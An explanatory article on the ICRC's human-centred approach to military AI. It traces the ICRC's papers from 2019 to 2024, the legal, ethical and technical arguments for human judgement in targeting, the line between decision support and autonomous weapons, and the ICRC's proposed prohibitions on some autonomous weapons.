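# The ICRC's human-centred approach to military AI, 2019 to 2024

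## The ICRC, the law of war and the documents of 2019 to 2024

The human-centred approach to military artificial intelligence (AI) is a position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that works to protect people in armed conflict. It focuses on how military AI affects people and whether the commanders and soldiers who use it can still meet their own legal and moral duties. The approach takes its name from the subtitle of the ICRC's twelve-page paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019). In *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2024), or the Challenges Report, the ICRC applied the approach to AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS), computerised tools that analyse data and give people descriptions, predictions or recommendations, including about whom and what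 to attack.

The ICRC asks for conditions on how armed forces use AI and for a prohibition on some autonomous weapon systems (AWS). An AWS is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention after someone activates it. The ICRC does not oppose military AI as such, and it uses machine learning itself, for instance in dashboards that help it anticipate humanitarian needs.

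### The ICRC's mandate

Five citizens of Geneva founded the ICRC in 1863. It is still a private association under Swiss law, but states have given it public tasks. The ICRC traces its mandate to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, the four treaties at the core of international humanitarian law (IHL). IHL limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people caught up in it. The Conventions allow ICRC delegates to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians. The statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which states adopted together with the Movement, also task the ICRC with working for the faithful application of IHL and preparing its further development.

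The ICRC, an aid organisation, publishes papers on software because its tasks include preparing new law, which also determines the audience for those papers. In *Championing IHL compliance in contemporary armed conflict* (2024), the ICRC's chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, says that the ICRC has submitted a Challenges Report to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent since 2003. At that conference, the states party to the Geneva Conventions meet the Movement and make joint commitments.

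The ICRC's reading of the law is influential because the organisation prepared drafts of the Conventions, publishes the standard commentaries on them and keeps staff in war zones, but it is not binding. States make IHL through treaties and through practice that becomes customary law, and courts apply it. On cyber operations, for example, the ICRC considers it inadequate to protect civilian objects only against physical damage, since most such operations disable systems or delete data without breaking anything. Many states agree that disabling a system can count as an "attack" under IHL, while others read the word more narrowly or have not taken a view. The ICRC accepts that the legal views and practice of states will show whether the existing law is sufficient. Its positions on AI are likewise not binding on states.

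### Three rules on attacks, and the review of new weapons

Much of the legal argument about AI in targeting concerns three IHL rules. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object's status can change within hours. In an example from the ICRC, an army requisitions a civilian taxi to carry soldiers to the front. The taxi can be a military objective while it carries them, but destroying it at any other time is unlikely to bring any military advantage.

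Under the rule of proportionality, attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Levelling an occupied apartment block to destroy one parked lorry would break this rule. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate how many civilians a planned strike would kill or injure, but someone still has to weigh that estimate against the military advantage, and IHL contains no formula for comparing the two.

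The rule of precautions requires attackers to take all feasible steps to reduce civilian harm. For example, if two available weapons would both destroy the target, a commander should choose the one that endangers fewer civilians.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires legal reviews of new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies only to parties to the Protocol, which do not include the United States and some other states. The ICRC calls legal reviews a common-sense measure for states outside the Protocol, because they help a state ensure that its forces can fight within its existing obligations. The ICRC also considers it only a minimum requirement that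 a new technology can be used lawfully. A technology that meets this requirement might still expose gaps in the rules, and states would then need to clarify or supplement those rules.

Machine learning complicates the review. A machine-learning system derives its rules from data instead of following instructions written by a programmer, as a conventional program does. Its behaviour therefore depends on that data, and even its developers may struggle to tell what it has learned. If it keeps learning after deployment, the version in use is no longer the one the reviewers tested.

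AI-DSS raise a more basic difficulty because a tool that only gives advice is not obviously a weapon, means or method of warfare, so a state might conclude that it has nothing to review. Writing on the ICRC's law and policy blog in August 2024, Zhou and Greipl proposed that states should include an AI-DSS in the legal review of a weapon system if the system incorporates the tool, or if the tool is part of how designers expect the weapon to work. They added that states should consider reviewing every other AI-DSS that contributes to decisions to use force, "at a minimum as a matter of policy or good practice". This wording leaves open whether Article 36 already obliges states to review these other tools.

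### The 2019 paper and the 2021 edit

The founding document, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict: A human-centred approach*, is dated 6 June 2019. It sets out the ICRC's own perspective and has no individual authors. It covers three military uses of AI: robotic systems, including weapons; cyber and information warfare; and decision-making, which the ICRC thought was perhaps the broadest and most far-reaching of the three. A shorter part covers humanitarian uses, such as matching names to find missing persons. The document's core demand is that people keep control over tasks, and judgement in decisions, that may have serious consequences for human life.

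An edited version, the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, went online on 18 March 2021 in the International Review of the Red Cross, a peer-reviewed journal that the ICRC publishes with Cambridge University Press. The journal filed it under "Reports and documents" and labels it an "ICRC Position Paper" on its website. The two versions share a title and most of their sentences, so a quotation from "the 2019 paper" may come from the 2021 version. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC dated the paper "2019 (updated in 2021)".

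The 2021 version kept the core demand almost word for word but changed the definitions. In 2019 the ICRC drew on Oxford Dictionaries to define AI as the use of computer systems for tasks "previously requiring human intelligence, cognition or reasoning". Taken literally, that would include a pocket calculator, since long division once required a human mind. The 2021 definition refers to tasks that require cognition, planning, reasoning or learning, and says only that people often associate such tasks with human intelligence. The 2019 version described machine learning systems as ones that use large amounts of data and "learn" from experience. The 2021 version describes them as systems that developers train on data, and adds that the data ultimately define how the system functions. This is the better description for military purposes, given the ICRC's warning that good, representative data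 from armed conflicts are scarce.

The largest change concerns AWS. In 2019 the ICRC asked states how much human supervision such a weapon needs, what ability there must be to switch it off, how predictable and reliable it must be, and what limits should apply to its tasks, targets, surroundings, movement and time in operation. By 2021 it was proposing controls on the weapon itself, such as its types of target, its range and duration of operation, and fail-safe mechanisms; on the environment, above all on use where civilians are present; and on the interaction between human and machine, so that a person can supervise the weapon and intervene. Between the two versions, the ICRC had worked on the question with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and the edited paper cites their joint report of June 2020.

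The ICRC accordingly strengthened its conclusions, adding that armed forces must approach AI in weapon systems "with great caution" and that limits are needed on both the types of AWS and the situations in which forces use them. The ICRC now calls for new binding rules, including outright prohibitions on some AWS, but neither version of the human-centred paper contains that call. The ICRC announced that position in May 2021, two months after the edited version went online.

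A smaller edit matters for AI-DSS. In 2019 the ICRC wrote that algorithmic analyses and predictions might help people make better decisions but might also lead to worse ones. In 2021 it attributed the danger to "over-reliance" on them. The 2021 wording focuses on the person using the tool, which fits what the ICRC says elsewhere about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information calls it into question. It is also slightly narrower, because a commander can check an output carefully and still act on an error that nobody could have detected in time. The 2019 sentence covered that case more plainly.

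The remaining changes mostly bring the text up to date. In 2019 the US Department of Defense had only asked an advisory board to develop principles for military AI. The department adopted five principles in early 2020, and the ICRC's 2021 text quotes the first, under which personnel "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they use. By then France had also set up the defence ethics committee it had promised.

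### The texts of 2024

The 2024 documents differ in standing but are easy to confuse, because several of the same people worked on them and their titles are similar.

The Challenges Report, subtitled *Building a Culture of Compliance for IHL to Protect Humanity in Today's and Future Conflicts*, is the document that states the ICRC's own position. The ICRC published the 88-page report on 26 September 2024, and the International Review put it online as an ICRC report on 31 January 2025. It is the sixth in a series that the ICRC prepares for the International Conference, and one of its declared aims is to outline the organisation's positions. Only part of it concerns AI. The chapter on new technologies of warfare, which the ICRC introduces as a statement of its "legal views", has separate sections on AWS, AI in military planning and decision-making, cyber operations, and outer space. States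 receive the report but do not negotiate or adopt it, so it commits only the ICRC.

Two studies came out before it. In November 2022 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, a teaching and research institute, held two expert workshops on AI-DSS. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making on the Use of Force […]: Current Developments and Potential Implications*, is dated March 2024. The Geneva Academy announced it on 13 May in *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024). Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Academy drafted the report, with contributions from Neil Davison and Georgia Hinds of the ICRC. It nevertheless carries a notice that its findings do not necessarily represent the ICRC's views. It aimed only for a preliminary understanding of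 the risks and left the precise measures and constraints to further research. The report is good evidence of what worried specialists in late 2022, but weaker evidence of what the ICRC thinks the law requires.

The other study is *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions: Computation and Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (2024) by Arthur Holland Michel, then a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs. He drew on interviews and research, according to the Geneva Academy's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Making* (2024), the notice for the 14 May event that launched both studies at ICRC headquarters. The study's abstract describes a subject wider than AI, covering what military decision-support systems in general do and which of their limitations could matter when people apply the law in the process leading to the use of force. Zhou and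 Greipl call the work an "ICRC-commissioned consultant report". The ICRC paid for the analysis and published it, but a consultant's findings are not a statement of the client's policy, so it is safest to attribute them to Holland Michel.

The blog series "Artificial intelligence in military decision-making" began on 29 August 2024, four weeks before the Challenges Report. Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, wrote the opening post with Greipl, and they invited legal, ethical, policy and technical experts to contribute. Some contributors have no connection with the ICRC. Wilson (2025), for example, wrote *AI, war and inhumanity* as a lecturer in law at the University of the West of Scotland, and her call for a "rehumanization" of military decisions is her own.

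Much of the opening post closely matches the Challenges Report, including the warning that a commander could become a "human rubber stamp" and the demand that armed forces keep AI-DSS out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. On those points it is a reliable guide to the ICRC's position. The post is more specific on legal review and includes a proposal that states consider reviewing every AI-DSS that contributes to decisions to use force. In the Challenges Report, the ICRC asks states to address the risks of AI-DSS when "reviewing the legality of" such tools, but the report's section on AI-DSS does not include that proposal. The proposal has the authority of the post's two authors, one of them an ICRC lawyer.

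## Why the 2019 paper requires human control and judgement

In 2019 the ICRC set out the principle that people must keep control over tasks, and judgement in decisions, that could seriously affect those caught up in armed conflict. The principle applies above all where lives are at risk and where specific IHL rules govern the task or decision. The ICRC does not define the two terms in the paper, but it uses "control" to mean the ability to direct, limit, supervise and stop what a system does, and "judgement" to mean a person's own assessment, in context, of whether an act is lawful and right. An operator who can call off a drone strike has some control over it, but exercises judgement only if they consider whether the target is lawful.

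The principle applies to all three of the paper's areas of concern: weapons and other robotic systems, cyber and information warfare, and decision-making. In the ICRC's view, a cyber tool that launches counter-attacks automatically might count as a "digital autonomous weapon". False information could lead to civilians being arrested or cut off from essential services.

Decision-making includes detention, where software may advise on whom to hold and for how long. The ICRC compares such tools with the risk-assessment algorithms that police and courts use for arrest, bail and sentencing. A bad recommendation could lead to a civilian losing years of freedom. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that detaining authorities must stay in direct contact with detainees, since they would otherwise lose insights they need for good decisions.

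The ICRC acknowledges an "inherent tension" in requiring human control and judgement, because developers build AI to do things that people would ordinarily do. It defends the requirement with a legal, an ethical and a technical argument.

### The legal argument

The legal argument has three premises:

- The rules of IHL bind human beings, who must comply with them and answer for violations.
- The rules on attacks (distinction, proportionality and precautions) require judgements that depend on the circumstances, and the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack must make them.
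- Combatants cannot transfer this responsibility to a machine, a piece of software or an algorithm.

The ICRC concludes that armed forces must design and use AI in a way that lets combatants make those judgements. This applies to AI-DSS as well as to weapons.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026, first published October 2025) supports the first premise on the grounds that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can apply the law only through what people decide and do. Few would dispute this, or argue that a computer program can be held legally responsible. The second premise is contested, because a person can make a judgement about a single strike or about a whole class of strikes in advance.

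### The ethical argument

The ethical argument concerns human agency, meaning that people themselves choose to use force. A decision to kill is a moral decision, and only a moral agent can take responsibility for it and recognise the dignity of the person it affects. Software is not a moral agent. The ICRC fears that if armed forces leave the decision to software, nobody will have made it in the sense that morality requires.

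The ICRC had been more specific in a 2018 report on ethics. It called for "a sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and the eventual consequences of an attack (quoted in Jensen 2020, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*). The 2019 paper gives more space to AI principles from other bodies, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Google and Microsoft. Google, for example, accepted that society may want a human to make the final decision in some sensitive contexts "no matter how accurate" the AI system is. Such statements show that the view is widely held but do little to explain why it is right.

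The ICRC also appeals to "humanity" and "public conscience". These terms come from the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of these principles in cases that treaties do not cover. Lawyers disagree about how much the clause adds to the law, so the ethical argument is harder to turn into a binding obligation than the legal one.

### The technical argument

The technical argument for human control concerns the weaknesses of machine learning. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, which the ICRC submitted to states in August 2019, distinguishes reliability from predictability. Reliability is how often a system fails, and predictability is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A system that identifies vehicles correctly 99 times in 100 may be fairly reliable, but a commander looking at a smoke-filled street still does not know whether it will identify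 a vehicle there correctly.

Many machine-learning systems are also opaque, meaning the user cannot find out how they got from input to output. They can be biased as well, for instance because the training data did not represent the place where an army uses them.

The ICRC regards the "semantic gap" as a more fundamental problem. An image classifier can learn which visual patterns go with the label "rifle" without any concept of a rifle, so it can make mistakes that a person never would. In the ICRC's example, researchers 3D-printed objects designed to fool a classifier, which identified a turtle as a rifle and a baseball as an espresso. This matters in war because each side has good reason to deceive the other's systems.

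By 2026 the semantic gap is the most dated part of the argument. The ICRC was describing software that labels images. Current general-purpose models can describe a scene, read the signs in it and relate it to a written intelligence report, so it is no longer accurate to say that machines in general cannot use context. These models still make mistakes, and people can still deceive them. Many weapons use much simpler software that matches sensor readings to a target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC warns that such a weapon might not distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one preparing to fire. It cites no test results for this, and a more capable system might do better.

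Other limits have changed less because they come from war itself. In its 2025 submission, the ICRC points out that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting starts, since each side keeps changing its tactics to surprise the other. A more capable model would still lack data on tactics an enemy has just invented. When decision-support tools feed into one another, an error in one can also spread through the whole planning process. Opacity remains a problem too, because current models can produce fluent explanations of their output that may not describe the process behind it.

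### A planned strike on a bridge

Some objects may be military objectives only because of their location, purpose or use. The ICRC lists a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross as an example. Suppose an army wants to destroy a road bridge before an enemy armoured column reaches it. The figures below are invented.

The commander must first establish that the bridge is a military objective. Software can track the column and estimate the chance that it will take this road, but the commander has to decide whether that evidence shows that destroying the bridge would offer a definite military advantage. That judgement may change within the hour if the column turns south.

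Software can do much of the estimating of expected civilian harm. From traffic records, drone video and phone signals, it might estimate that 15 civilians would die in a strike at noon and two in a strike at three in the morning. It can also model the blast from each available weapon and the likely damage to nearby houses. If the bridge also carries a town's water main, the planners must include the foreseeable effects of cutting it, because indirect harm counts. Commanders who already use such estimates treat them as one source of information among others. The estimates also help commanders take precautions. If the column is not due until dawn, the commander should strike at night.

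The remaining question is whether two expected deaths and the loss of a town's water would be excessive in relation to the advantage. If the strike would delay the column by a day, that day might allow a surrounded brigade to escape, or it might be worth almost nothing because the army has no plan to use it. Lives and hours of delay have no common unit. A program could label the strike "proportionate" only if its developers had given it an exchange rate between the two, or if it had derived one from past decisions. Either way, people would have done the weighing earlier, without knowing about this bridge, town or brigade. The ICRC's legal argument is against using that earlier weighing in place of a judgement about this strike, and does not dispute the casualty estimate.

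### Does the law require a person to judge?

An opponent can accept everything in the bridge example and still deny that IHL requires a human judgement, arguing that the law requires only that an attack be lawful, however the attacker decides on it.

The US government addressed part of this question in March 2019 at a meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose member states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) accepts the ICRC's first premise, that the rules on attacks impose duties on combatants and parties to a conflict, not on machines. But it treats a machine's assessment as evidence that a combatant may sometimes rely on. Whether doing so is lawful depends, among other things, on how often the system mistakes civilian objects for military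 ones, whether the operator gives the output proper weight against other information, and how urgent the decision is.

The United States considers it reasonable to treat the target as a military objective if the system rarely makes that mistake, intelligence reports support its output and combat is under way. The operator should look for more information first if the system often makes the mistake, the context contradicts its output and there is no hurry. For example, an army that plans to destroy a bridge in two days would struggle to claim urgency under this test.

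The US paper goes further on weapons. It says that a commander may lawfully activate a weapon that will strike targets the commander does not yet know about. Examples are anti-tank mines in a mountain pass and a system that shoots down incoming rockets. When activating the weapon, the commander still judges whether it will reliably hit military objectives and whether the overall risk to civilians would be excessive. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) had already said that the machine itself need not make legal assessments. In the US view, a person still decides what is excessive, but may do so in advance, before the details of the strikes are known.

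Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, departs further from the ICRC. He quotes the 2019 paper and denies that the rules on precautions require human judgement at all. He says they "prescribe a particular analysis that must be completed", and that autonomous systems may one day complete it at least as well as people. He cites Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in May 2019 that human control can be a useful means of applying the law but should not be "an end in itself". Lawyers usually test proportionality by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done, but the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen also cites, argues that the rule is not inherently tied to commanders' judgement.

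Jensen uses the scholar Merel Ekelhof's example of a fighter pilot who attacks in bad weather. The pilot cannot see the target and relies on the aircraft's computer, the weapon's guidance system and the checks that others made before take-off. This is a good objection to any theory that requires the person who releases the weapon to make every legal judgement. It is a weaker objection to the ICRC's position, because in the example a targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed that particular target.

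Later US policy has kept human judgement but not specified how much is needed. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an earlier government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The article describes the human role as authorising force before deployment. In 2024 the United States told the United Nations that IHL already provides the applicable framework for such weapons.

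According to the CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee that month endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law.

The ICRC replies most fully in its 2026 paper, which starts with the text of Additional Protocol I. The Protocol imposes some of the duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC takes this to mean people, who may use machines for technical tasks but may not delegate the legal determination to them. It also argues that each strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, so the user must assess at that moment every strike the weapon might make, over the whole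 area and period of its operation. The United States had said in 2019 that activation alone might not be an attack, and the ICRC acknowledges that views on this differ.

The ICRC also relies on what states have said. In 2019 the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed that human judgement is "essential" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. Seventy states made a similar statement in 2022. In a 2024 submission the ICRC cites the group's 2023 report, in which the group said that control over these weapons is needed to uphold compliance with IHL. The CCW works by consensus, so the United States did not block the 2019 wording. That counts against Jensen's broad claim that it makes no legal difference who does the judging. But it does not establish that a person must judge each target, because "essential" does not specify when the judgement must take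 place or how much the person must know. The text of the law and the practice of states still allow both readings on that point.

### If machines made fewer errors than soldiers

Supporters of autonomy often argue that it could save civilian lives. The US government made this case to the CCW in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* and developed it in 2019. It expects autonomy to bring more precise weapons, better decisions under stress and automatic logs that would help investigators. It also suggests that using an autonomous system might be a precaution commanders should take where the system would discriminate better than artillery or a minefield.

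Harper (2024), in *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded?*, suggests that AI could improve proportionality assessments if software can combine detailed battlefield information with the whole body of IHL. She also warns that soldiers further removed from the decision to kill may find killing easier. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges objections that rest on machines not being human, including the claim that machines can never comply with IHL because they lack understanding and compassion. Bo (2025), by contrast, rejects comparing humans with autonomous weapons, or human error with machine error. The ICRC's view gives one reason to be wary of such comparisons. Because a person always decides to launch the weapon, the actual comparison is between people using different tools.

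If good evidence showed that machines make fewer errors than soldiers, though, the technical argument for human control would be much weaker. There would still need to be proof that the machines perform this well under realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to deceive them. A low average error rate can also hide a flaw shared by every copy of the software, which could cause the same mistake across a whole front.

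Part of the legal argument would still hold even if systems made fewer errors. A lower error rate makes it more reasonable to rely on a system when identifying targets, and the ICRC already accepts that commanders may use such tools. But counting errors requires a right answer to compare with. Investigators can often establish afterwards whether a vehicle was a tank, but not whether two deaths were excessive for the one-day delay gained by destroying a bridge. Researchers could measure how often a program agrees with experienced commanders, but they would then be using human judgement as the standard. The commander who relied on the program would also remain accountable for the attack.

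If AI systems became more accurate than people, only the ethical argument would remain intact, because it does not depend on accuracy. But it would be harder to defend if human decisions led to more civilian deaths. The ICRC would have to explain to the victims' families why human agency was worth the additional deaths, and the 2019 paper contains no such explanation. In many cases, a person can avoid this problem by consulting the more accurate system before deciding, but not when there is no time to decide, as with an incoming rocket.

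### Why the principle needs more specific rules

The ICRC says in the 2019 paper that human control and judgement "is not sufficient in itself" to guard against the risks of AI. People may have formal authority over a system but lack the time to intervene or the knowledge of what it is doing. They may also trust it too much, or use it as a "moral buffer" to shift responsibility away from themselves. The ICRC therefore also asks for predictability, reliability, explainability and a lack of bias, and for rigorous tests in realistic environments before a system goes into operation. It repeated the point in an April 2020 summary of its position.

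The 2019 paper also accepts that general principles may need specific principles, guidelines or rules for particular uses. An officer reviewing a proposed strike on a bridge cannot tell from the words "human judgement" how long the review should take, what information it must include or when to refuse a tool altogether. An officer reviewing a detention faces different legal rules and needs different answers.

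## Where decision support ends and an autonomous weapon begins

The ICRC wants different rules for software that advises an officer and for a weapon that selects its own targets, so it matters whether anyone can reliably tell the two apart. In the 2024 expert report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, Greipl identifies two differences. The first is that an AI decision support system can contribute at any stage of a decision to use force, while an autonomous weapon acts only at the last stage, when it selects a target and strikes. The second is that a human still chooses the target when using a decision support system.

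After a person launches an autonomous weapon system (AWS), its sensors compare the surroundings with a target profile, and a match triggers the strike (ICRC, 2021). The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. An AWS does not need AI, and some writers describe mines as crude AWS. Armed forces already use more advanced ones, such as shipboard defences against incoming missiles and loitering weapons that attack radars.

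### Advice at every level of command

Decisions about force begin long before anyone fires. According to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review of existing tools, armed forces are building AI into a complex, multilayered process. Military planners usually distinguish four levels, which the table illustrates with invented examples from the planned strike on a bridge.

| Level | Decision | Advice that software might give |
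|---|---|---|
| Political | A government decides whether to enter the war | Whether a neighbour's troop movements look like an exercise or an invasion |
| Strategic | The high command decides to stop the enemy's armour short of the capital | How long the enemy can keep its advance supplied |
| Operational | A regional headquarters decides to cut the river crossings | Which crossings would delay the enemy most |
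| Tactical | A commander decides to strike one bridge at three in the morning | Which weapon to use, and from which direction |

The advice can be descriptive, predictive or prescriptive. A descriptive output reports the current situation, such as 40 armoured vehicles on the northern road. A predictive output estimates what will happen, for instance that the column will probably reach the bridge by dawn. A prescriptive output recommends an action, such as striking the bridge at three.

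An error in a descriptive tool can do as much damage as one in a prescriptive tool, although prescriptive tools look most like autonomous weapons because they propose the attack itself. If the software labels a convoy of farm lorries as military, every later prediction and recommendation starts from that label, and an officer who sees only the recommendation may not know that the label is open to question. Errors at the higher levels also spread further. A faulty ranking of river crossings, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not address, could lead to strikes on several bridges whose destruction brings little advantage, even if each tactical commander chooses the weapon and the hour with care.

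### One recognition program in three settings

In its 2019 paper, the ICRC pointed out that automatic target recognition software could form the basis of future autonomous weapons or support people who make targeting decisions, so the code alone does not determine which kind of system it belongs to. An army could, for example, buy a program that finds missile launchers in drone video and install the same version in three places.

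In an intelligence centre, the program draws a box around each possible launcher. An analyst examines the image, compares it with intercepted radio traffic and discards most of the detections. This is decision support with a descriptive output, and a false detection wastes a few minutes of the analyst's time.

In a targeting headquarters, the program adds each detection to a strike list, with coordinates and a suggested weapon, and an officer approves or rejects each entry. This is still decision support, since no attack happens without the officer's approval. But the officer now has to notice and reject any false detections, perhaps without ever seeing the video.

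The army also installs the program on a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Here a detection starts the attack, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon. The person who launched it chose an area, a period and a type of target, but not the particular launcher it attacks. If the program mistakes a milk tanker for a launcher, nobody is asked to check before the drone attacks.

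The ICRC proposes sorting all three by whether a person chooses the specific target. By this test, a weapon can be autonomous even while an operator watches it. In 2021 the ICRC found that operators supervised almost all existing AWS in real time and could override them or switch them off. Such a weapon may fire if its operator does nothing, whereas there is no attack unless the officer in the targeting headquarters acts.

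A small change can turn a weapon that needs a person's approval to fire into an autonomous one. The ICRC gives the example of remote-controlled "sentry guns", which some forces have placed at borders and military bases. By 2021, these guns already selected human targets autonomously. As far as the ICRC knew, a person still had to authorise fire, but companies had offered versions without that step. The ICRC says that removing it might take only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine, and that a malfunction or a hacker could have the same effect. Recognition software on one machine could also trigger a weapon on another. Lawyers who reviewed only the second machine would see an ordinary launcher that responds to commands, so they need to examine the whole network.

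### When approval takes seconds

The strike list is harder to classify when it grows faster than officers can study it. Greipl asks how far a process in which a person approves recommendations so quickly that approval is a formality differs from an autonomous weapon.

In November 2023, during the war in Gaza, the Israeli army described on its website a system called the Gospel, which recommends targets to intelligence staff. The army said its goal was for the machine's recommendation to match a person's identification completely. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into another system, Lavender, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that in the first weeks of the war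 it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong about one time in ten.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and that army directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

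Nobody outside the army has been able to check these accounts against its records. The officers had direct experience, but they were anonymous and spoke mostly about the early weeks of the war. The army's reply describes what its directives require, but does not show what analysts did under pressure. Lavender resembles the recognition program in the intelligence centre if the army is right, and the strike list with almost no review if the officers are. In both accounts a person authorised each attack, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon.

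The officers' figures show that such an authorisation can add little. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 names in an hour. With an error rate of one in ten, about 18 of those people would not be militants. Checking that the target is a man would catch only the women among them. The officer would miss most of the errors, so those attacks would go ahead much as they would if the software had triggered them itself.

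The officer still knows who the target is and can refuse, and investigators can later ask the officer to explain the decision. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which target it will select, so they cannot refuse a particular one. Under the ICRC's test, the strike list is therefore still decision support, provided that approving a name counts as choosing a target, which it does only in a thin sense. The ICRC objects to autonomous weapons because people lose control and judgement over the use of force, and an officer with 20 seconds to decide keeps some control but very little judgement. The distinction between the systems accurately describes how they work, but it is a poor guide to how much thought went into an attack.

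### Why the ICRC proposes different rules

The ICRC had called for international limits on autonomous weapons since 2015 but left open whether these should be binding. On 12 May 2021 it recommended new legally binding rules, consisting of two prohibitions and a set of restrictions.

One prohibition would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC includes, for example, weapons whose targeting parameters change through machine learning during use. It argues that existing law already forbids some of these weapons as indiscriminate, so the treaty prohibition would partly make an existing rule explicit.

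The other proposed ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. It goes further because it would protect enemy soldiers whom an army may lawfully attack by other means. The ICRC justifies it partly on ethical grounds and partly by the need to protect civilians and fighters who are *hors de combat*, such as the wounded and those who surrender. Unlike a tank, a soldier can stop being a lawful target within a second by raising his hands in surrender.

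For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes four kinds of restriction:

- on targets, for instance allowing only objects that are military by nature;
- on how long, how widely and on what scale a force uses the weapon;
- on situations, for instance allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- on the interaction between human and machine, so that people can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it.

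The restriction on targets would rule out an autonomous strike on the bridge, which is not military by nature, but would still allow a ship to shoot down a missile. In 2021 the ICRC found that armed forces already kept most of their autonomous weapons within similar limits, and it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from mines. The proposal would therefore turn much of existing practice into law before that practice changed. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General on autonomous weapons, the ICRC again recommended the two prohibitions, along with restrictions on all other autonomous weapons.

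One of the ICRC's supporting arguments is that autonomy makes attacks less precise, not more precise as some proponents expect, because the user knows less about the eventual target. The user does know less, but it does not follow that the weapon will miss more often or hit more bystanders, and proponents usually mean precision in that sense.

The ICRC has not proposed a treaty on decision support. In their 2024 blog post, Zhou and Greipl instead propose measures and constraints on how armed forces design and use the tools. The ICRC treats autonomous weapons differently because it sees danger even in their intended use, when the user does not choose the specific target. The user of an AI-DSS still makes that choice, and may make it well or badly depending on training, time and the information on the screen.

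Decision support is probably the more widely used technology, yet it falls under the softer rules. Stewart and Hinds (2023), writing as ICRC advisers in *Algorithms of war*, observed that autonomous weapons had dominated the debate while decision support received less attention. Al-Monitor (2026) cited experts in August who said there was still no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. The ICRC's strictest proposal would therefore ban something that may not yet have happened, but not a program that names thousands of people for an officer to approve. Such a treaty might even encourage armies to keep a nominal approver to avoid its terms.

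Part of this objection has reasonable answers. Even under softer new rules, every attack must still meet the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions, whatever software the attackers consulted. "Decision support" covers tools as different as a weather map and a strike list, so a single prohibition would be either too broad to accept or too vague to apply. It is also easier to ban a weapon before armies depend on it.

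In its 2025 submission on military AI, the ICRC said that the form and content of measures may vary with the use, that states may need additional legal instruments for specific risks, and that they should give priority to the applications that pose the greatest risks to people. By that standard, there is a strong case for separate binding rules on software that nominates people for attack, such as a duty to give the approver the underlying evidence. The ICRC's reasoning supports treating decision support and autonomous weapons differently, but it does not show that every kind of decision support should remain under guidance alone.

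### The treaty proposal, 2023 to 2026

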